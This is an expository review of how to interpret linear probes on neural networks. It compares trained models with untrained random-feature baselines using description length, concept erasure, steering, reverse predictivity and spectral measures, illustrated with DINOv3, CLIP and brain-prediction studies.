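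Training shortened the message for every label. Voita and Titov present this as a difference that accuracy hides, but that depends partly on how one reads accuracy. For parts of speech, the random layer's error rate (4.3%) is nearly double the trained layer's (2.2%), while its message is only 53% longer.

The table better shows what the random layers contribute. For parts of speech, they supply 168 of the 270 kilobits that the trained layer saves over the word vectors, or 62%. They supply 68% for grammatical relations, 12% for types of phrase, and 9% for roles. For coreference, they make the message longer. So the size of the untrained baseline varies greatly between labels, even within one network. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because a second code, which counts the probe's weights directly, puts the share for types of phrase at 53% instead of 12%.

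Description length also grows with the dataset, as Pimentel and Cotterell point out, so only lengths for the same set of labels are comparable.

### When the score misses what training did

Training can teach a network something that a probe's score misses, as happened with the molecule-building network. When an untrained copy matches the score, the likelihood ratio is near 1, so the score should barely change a researcher's belief about whether training taught the network anything.

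A trained network may also hold the label in a form that is easier to use. Description length captures part of this, since it is shorter when a probe learns quickly from the activations. But inside the network, the label has to be usable by later layers, whose weights are fixed. If the label is spread across hundreds of random features, a new probe can be trained to combine them, but a later layer can use the label only if training has already given that layer suitable weights.

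A network can also represent a label in a way that a linear probe can't decode. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95% of new problems right, so its hidden states determined the answer. A linear probe on those states was right only about 20% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, where a rotation can do the arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded too.

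A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing, as Braun notes. A more powerful probe is less likely to miss a representation that is present, but it can do more of the computation itself, whether the network is trained or untrained.

### Does the architecture force linear readability?

Saurez and colleagues ran the experiment to support their explanation that linear probes work because of the transformer's architecture. Earlier theory had attributed the probes' success to next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent. A transformer passes information through linear maps. Attention applies a matrix to the vectors it moves between positions, and the output layer applies another to compute a score for each token. They argue that any feature the model reads through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context, where a linear probe can find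 it too.

The central theorem is weaker than it sounds because it covers only "communicable" features, which by definition a linear map can recover. If a map computes w·h from the hidden state h, only the part of h along w affects the result, and w is the same in every context. The theorem does not show which features a model will communicate this way. A transformer's feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so they can combine several directions to compute a feature that no single direction carries.

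The division experiment supports the weaker claim that a linear output layer pushes a model towards linear codes, since the model with a nonlinear output often had no linear code. The experiment doesn't count against the random-feature explanation, because the quotient depends on the combination of two numbers. There are 9,312 possible pairs, so random features of ordinary width would also represent the quotient poorly.

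The architectural and random-feature accounts explain different probe scores. The architectural account explains little about why probes succeed on untrained copies, because an untrained copy has the same linear maps as a trained model, but training has not shaped them to carry a particular label. In a trained model, the architectural account makes a high score more likely if the model uses the label to predict text, which raises the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Random features determine the denominator, which is the probability of a high score if the model does not use the label. For a low-degree label, both probabilities are high, so the probe's success remains weak evidence that the model uses the label.

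Another of their results is harder to explain with random features. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vector for a word such as "France" with the vectors for phrases that only imply it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four datasets, between 86% and 98% of attention heads produced vectors that were more similar when the phrase implied the word than when it didn't. Random embeddings give "France" and "Eiffel" unrelated vectors, so in an untrained copy of the model these similarities should be mostly accidental.

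### From encoded to used

Suppose the comparison with untrained copies comes out clearly in favour of training. The network may still not use what the probe found. A common test is to delete the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, by replacing each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h·w) w,

and to see whether the network gets worse at its task.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that this test often fails to delete the information. Suppose a network stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the label from the second. If the network reads the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need the label. In small models trained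 to track parities, permutations and bracket depth, a probe refitted after such a deletion almost always recovered the original accuracy.

Jiang then repeated the deletion, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions had been deleted. On parities and permutations, deleting one direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 4%, so the damage did not come simply from deleting many directions.

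One network was an exception, because its performance did not change after 23 directions were deleted, even though a new probe was then only 51.4% accurate, when guessing gives 50%. The network either didn't need the label at that layer or also encoded it nonlinearly, in a form this method can't erase. The method also did not always fully erase the label in larger models. In pretrained ones, only 4 of 16 attempts brought the probe down to chance.

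In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used gradients to measure how sensitive a model's next-token loss is to small changes along a probe's directions. They compared this with the sensitivity along random directions and subtracted the same quantity for a control-task probe. For twelve concepts in Pythia-1B, 59% of the measurements were positive in the first 32 training steps and 90% from step 64 onwards. In nine of the twelve, sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity. Sensitivity often fell later while probe scores stayed high, so decodability is a poor guide to when the training loss depends on a concept.

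Researchers can also add a direction instead of deleting it. In this method, called *steering*, they add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour shifts as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts a consistent shift as evidence that the representation influences behaviour, but warns that the added vector may alter several features at once or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

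*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) formally defines *interchange interventions*, which test a more specific hypothesis. Suppose a network takes two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and a researcher thinks that one part of its activations records whether the first pair matches. The researcher runs the network on an input where the first pair matches, replaces that part with its values from an input where the first pair doesn't match, and checks whether the answer flips. The score is the share of swaps that change the output as the hypothesis predicts.

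To find which part of the network to intervene on, researchers fit an *alignment map* from the activations to the variables in their hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be any function, under mild conditions any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network. In its experiments, flexible maps reached nearly perfect scores on randomly initialised networks and also worked on new test data. Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test stricter, but requires assuming that the network represents the variables linearly. An intervention that works equally well on an untrained copy of the network is no better evidence of learning than a probe that does.

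## Measures that tell a learned linear code from a random expansion

A probe can score nearly perfectly on both a trained network and its untrained copy, even though their activations are arranged very differently. The label may account for most of the variation in the trained network's activations, while in the untrained copy it may be just one of many functions that a weighted sum of random features can reproduce. Kutluozen and colleagues proposed three measures to tell these cases apart.

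The formal version of their proposition about random features, described in the first section, also says how many features are enough. To predict k labels with a total mean squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ, it suffices to have

D ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ).

Here K is the largest size a random feature can take, and R is the largest norm of any label under the features' kernel. As in the random kitchen sinks bound, the number grows with R².

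### Reverse predictivity and its ceiling

Let z(x) be the list of k labels for input x, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. We can always split the activations into a part that is linear in the labels and a remainder e(x) that is uncorrelated with them:

h(x) = A z(x) + μ + e(x).

Kutluozen and colleagues call the network a *linear world model* of these labels if the remainder has little variance compared with A z(x). This condition is much stricter than decodability, which places no limit on the remainder.

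An ordinary probe predicts the labels from the activations, and we can call its score the forward R². *Reverse predictivity* is the R² of a regression in the other direction, from the labels to all the activations:

reverse R² = (variance of A z) / (variance of A z + variance of e),

where the variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its entries. Suppose 12 units of a 768-unit layer each copy one label, and the other 756 units hold unrelated functions with the same variance. The forward R² is 1 and the reverse R² is 12/768, or 0.016. If the unrelated functions had a hundredth of that variance, the reverse R² would be 0.61, although the layer would hold exactly the same information.

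The two scores are closely related. Let λᵢ be the variance of the activations' i-th principal component, and let aᵢ be the share of that variance that the labels explain. Then

reverse R² = Σ λᵢ aᵢ / Σ λᵢ.

With unlimited data and no penalty, the sum of the aᵢ is k times the average forward R². The reverse R² therefore depends on how much of the labels the activations capture and whether they capture them in strong or weak components.

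Even a perfect linear code can't always reach a reverse R² of 1. A linear prediction from r independent labels spans at most r dimensions, and no r dimensions contain more variance than the r strongest principal components. The reverse R² therefore has a ceiling,

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_D).

Dividing by C_r gives the share of the attainable variance that the labels take up, which makes networks with different spectra easier to compare.

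### Spectral concentration and transfer

*Spectral concentration* is the average of a₁ to a_r, the shares that the labels explain in the r strongest components. Repeating the reverse regression on these components, rescaled to equal variance, gives this average. It is close to 1 if these components are all linear functions of the labels. Including more components eventually lowers the average for any network, because the aᵢ sum to at most r, so the average over m components is at most r/m.

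The last measure is how well a probe transfers to a condition it was not trained on. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates this with red and blue triangles and circles. A researcher trains a linear classifier to tell triangles from circles using only the red shapes, then tests it on the blue ones. If shape and colour lie along perpendicular directions, the classifier works equally well on both colours.

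A classifier can transfer less well when the representation is curved. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* gives the example of points on a ring. A classifier that separates top from bottom on the left half also works on the right half if the ring is flat, but does worse if the ring bends out of its plane. Transfer can also develop through learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a classifier for a task's context carried over from one set of stimuli to another once monkeys had learned the task. At the start of learning, neurons selective for context in one set tended not to be selective for it in the other.

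### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the measures on cases where they knew the right answer. They drew two labels uniformly from a square and passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, then through a ReLU network with h hidden units and h outputs. They compared random networks with networks trained to output the two labels through a linear readout. Some training runs used *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights at every step.

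The random network's forward R² reached nearly 1 at about 100 units. At 1,024 units, forward R² could not distinguish any of the networks:

| Network with 1,024 units | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
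| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The last column shows results for a probe trained on points within 0.8 of the square's centre and tested on the rest. Narrower random networks did worse on this test and on spectral concentration, so only reverse R² clearly set random networks apart at every width.

They had expected the random network's reverse R² to approach zero as the network grew wider, and they attribute the plateau near 0.2 to finite width. The kernel at initialization suggests instead that the reverse R² should level off above zero, because the share of variance in each eigenmode settles at a fixed value as a random network widens. In this simulation, linear functions of the labels already explained 25% of the variance of the cosines fed to the network. The plateau can be much higher. It is about 0.74 for the wide ReLU layer on 20 coin tosses in the kernel section, with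 the tosses themselves as the labels. A high reverse R² is therefore evidence of training only if an untrained copy scores lower.

### Why weight decay matters

Both networks learned the labels perfectly, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.78 comes from how they were regularized. Reading a label from a weak component takes large readout weights, so a penalty on the weights favours encoding the labels in strong components.

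In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict n numbers and found that the last hidden layer's activations collapsed into an n-dimensional subspace. They found this on six datasets from robot control, driving and age estimation. The collapse did not occur without weight decay, but a small amount was enough.

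Their theory treats the last layer's activations H as freely adjustable. If W is the output matrix, W⁺ its pseudoinverse and Y the matrix of labels, then without a penalty every solution of the form

H = W⁺Y + (I − W⁺W) Z

fits the labels perfectly, whatever Z is. The second term does not affect the output, so nothing in training removes it. A penalty on the activations makes it costly, and the best solution then sets it to zero.

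Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same collapse in earlier layers. With too little weight decay, their networks for driving images reached low training and test error without collapsing, so a low reverse R² may mean only that training did not remove the unrelated variance. In another experiment, too much weight decay made predictions worse.

### DINOv3 on cartoon scenes

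The simulated networks were trained to predict the same labels as the probes, whereas large image networks are usually trained on other objectives. Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabeled images. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western landscape. Every scene contained four people and two animals, and the horizontal position and depth of each gave 12 labels in total. The probes took the 768 activations of the transformer's summary token as input.

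| Measure, averaged over the two styles | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed ridge penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when a probe transfers to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Here the forward scores differ, so 768 random features were not enough to match forward decoding from the pretrained networks. More than half of the difference under the fixed penalty was an artifact, because the random networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained ones, and the same penalty therefore constrained their probes much more. The remaining gap was largest for the animals, which are small.

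The tenfold difference in reverse R² comes mostly from where the labels lie in the spectrum. Rescaling all 768 components to equal variance gave scores of 0.009 and 0.006, a ratio similar to that of the cross-validated forward scores. Pretraining had moved the positions into stronger components. In one style, the pretrained model's 17 strongest components held 90% of the variance that the labels could predict, while untrained copies needed 55 to 59.

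A linear probe on the raw pixels of the scenes, shrunk to 32 × 32, reached a forward R² of 0.995, higher than on DINOv3. The pixels' reverse R² was 0.17, about the same as DINOv3's and 42% of the pixels' ceiling. Positions were therefore at least as linearly readable before the images entered the network, and the untrained copy scored low because its random layers obscured them. The tenfold gap shows that pretraining produced a network that keeps positions prominent, but it doesn't show that pretraining discovered a linear code for them.

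Kutluozen and colleagues consider a probe's transfer between styles the strongest sign of learned structure. In a separate test on activations averaged over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the pretrained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The pretrained network's advantage across styles depends on the architecture. For CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.34 with pretrained weights and 0.31 with random ones. An untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one, though its untrained normalization layers make that comparison less reliable.

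### When better decoding comes with a lower reverse R²

The positions could be decoded more accurately from larger DINOv3 networks but explained a smaller share of the networks' variance. From the smallest model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A larger general-purpose network can represent many things besides 12 positions, so its lower reverse R² is no reason to think it represents the positions worse.

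The comparison with untrained copies sometimes reversed on three standard image collections. dSprites contains simple white shapes, 3D Shapes contains single objects in a coloured room, and MPI3D contains rendered images of a robot arm. Each pair below lists the value for the pretrained network first and the average for five untrained copies second.

| Dataset and network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
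|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| dSprites, CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes, DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D, DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

The untrained DINOv3 networks had most of their variance in two to four dimensions. In simple images of a single object, the object's position, size and colour account for much of the pixel variation. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84. A random network that passes on the main variation in its input can therefore score very well. Dividing by the ceiling put DINOv3 ahead on MPI3D but made little difference on dSprites, where both ceilings were about 0.8.

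The result can also depend on how the labels are encoded. Suppose two units hold the cosine and sine of a uniformly distributed angle. If the labels are the cosine and sine, the reverse R² is 1. If the label is the angle in degrees, it is only 0.30, because a straight line fits the sine poorly and the cosine not at all. On 3D Shapes, replacing cosines and sines with plain numbers moved DINOv3's reverse R² from 0.56 below that of its untrained copies to 0.08 above it.

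### Weak, sparse and curved codes

The most serious objection to these measures is that variance is a poor guide to what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used the same statistic as reverse R² on networks with 32 binary inputs. The networks learned to report two labels that were equally important to the task: the value of one input, and whether the sum of four others was odd. They reported both perfectly on new examples. Yet the easy label, the value of one input, explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%, according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

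This ranking is the opposite of what a measure of learning should give. A probe could decode the easy label from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The hard label is a parity of four inputs out of 32. There are 35,960 such parities, so 1,000 random features would capture at most 2.8% of the variance of each on average. Forward decoding of the parity is therefore strong evidence of training, even though its reverse R² is low. The network also used its representation of the parity. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the parity's direction, the reported parity flipped and the easy label stayed the same, except under extremely large shifts.

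Harder labels also tended to produce sparser activations, in which fewer units respond. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based measures underrate sparse codes, and suggest using transfer tests or sparse autoencoders to find them. Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance wouldn't solve the problem, because many components are noise.

Curved codes cause a different problem, because a reverse regression on the encoded value alone can only fit a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a language model tracks the number of characters in the current line of text. In a probe trained to choose among 150 possible counts, six dimensions captured 82% of the variance in the 150 weight vectors. A reverse regression on the count alone would miss most of a code that curves through six dimensions.

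*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) proposes a probe that searches for nonlinear functions of the label that are linearly decodable from the activations. Such a probe could find the cosine and sine of an angle without the researcher supplying them, but its results would still need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

Training can also make a nonlinearly encoded variable readable by a linear probe. Prior-data fitted networks are transformers trained on many artificial datasets to predict new points from a few examples. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) used a linear probe to predict the frequency of a sine wave from such networks. The R² averaged 0.951 across five trained networks and was 0.089 for the same architectures with random weights. In a related test, a nonlinear probe scored at least 0.99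 on random weights, so the frequency was encoded there, but not linearly. Frequency is not a simple function of a wave's sampled values, and for labels like this the forward score is enough to separate trained from untrained networks.

### Separating variance from alignment in brain prediction

Reverse predictivity, which measures how well neurons predict a network's units, comes from research comparing image networks with the brain. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) found that good networks predicted about 50% of the variance of neurons in the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, but that many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons. Neurons from different monkeys predicted each other equally well in both directions, so Muzellec and Kar concluded that the networks contain dimensions the brain lacks.

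However, a network can raise its reverse score by concentrating its variance. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) added a training penalty that made the variances of the principal components fall off faster. The activations occupied fewer effective dimensions, and the share of the units' variance that neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%, but the network became worse at predicting the neurons.

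Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, separated the two influences. They predicted neurons from 516 layers of 32 image networks and wrote the error as

error = Σ Wᵢ Eᵢ.

Here Wᵢ measures task-model alignment as the share of the neural responses that lies along the network's i-th eigenmode. Eᵢ is the fraction of that share left unpredicted, and depends only on the eigenvalues, the number of training images and the ridge penalty. This is the learning-curve formula with neural responses as the labels. For IT, its predictions explained 97% of the variation in the measured errors.

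Because the two factors are separate, one can calculate the error of a hypothetical network that combines the eigenvalues of a trained ResNet-50 with the alignments of an untrained one, or the reverse. The trained network's alignments gave a low error for IT, and swapping the eigenvalues made little difference. The advantage of training therefore came from alignment, even though the two networks' eigenvalues were quite different.

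Training made only a small difference in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Many V1 neurons respond to edges and local contrast, which are fairly simple functions of the image, so random features should predict their responses well. The same swap would work for probe labels, since it needs only the labels and each network's eigenmodes. It would show whether a trained network's advantage comes from better-aligned eigenmodes or from a change in their variances.
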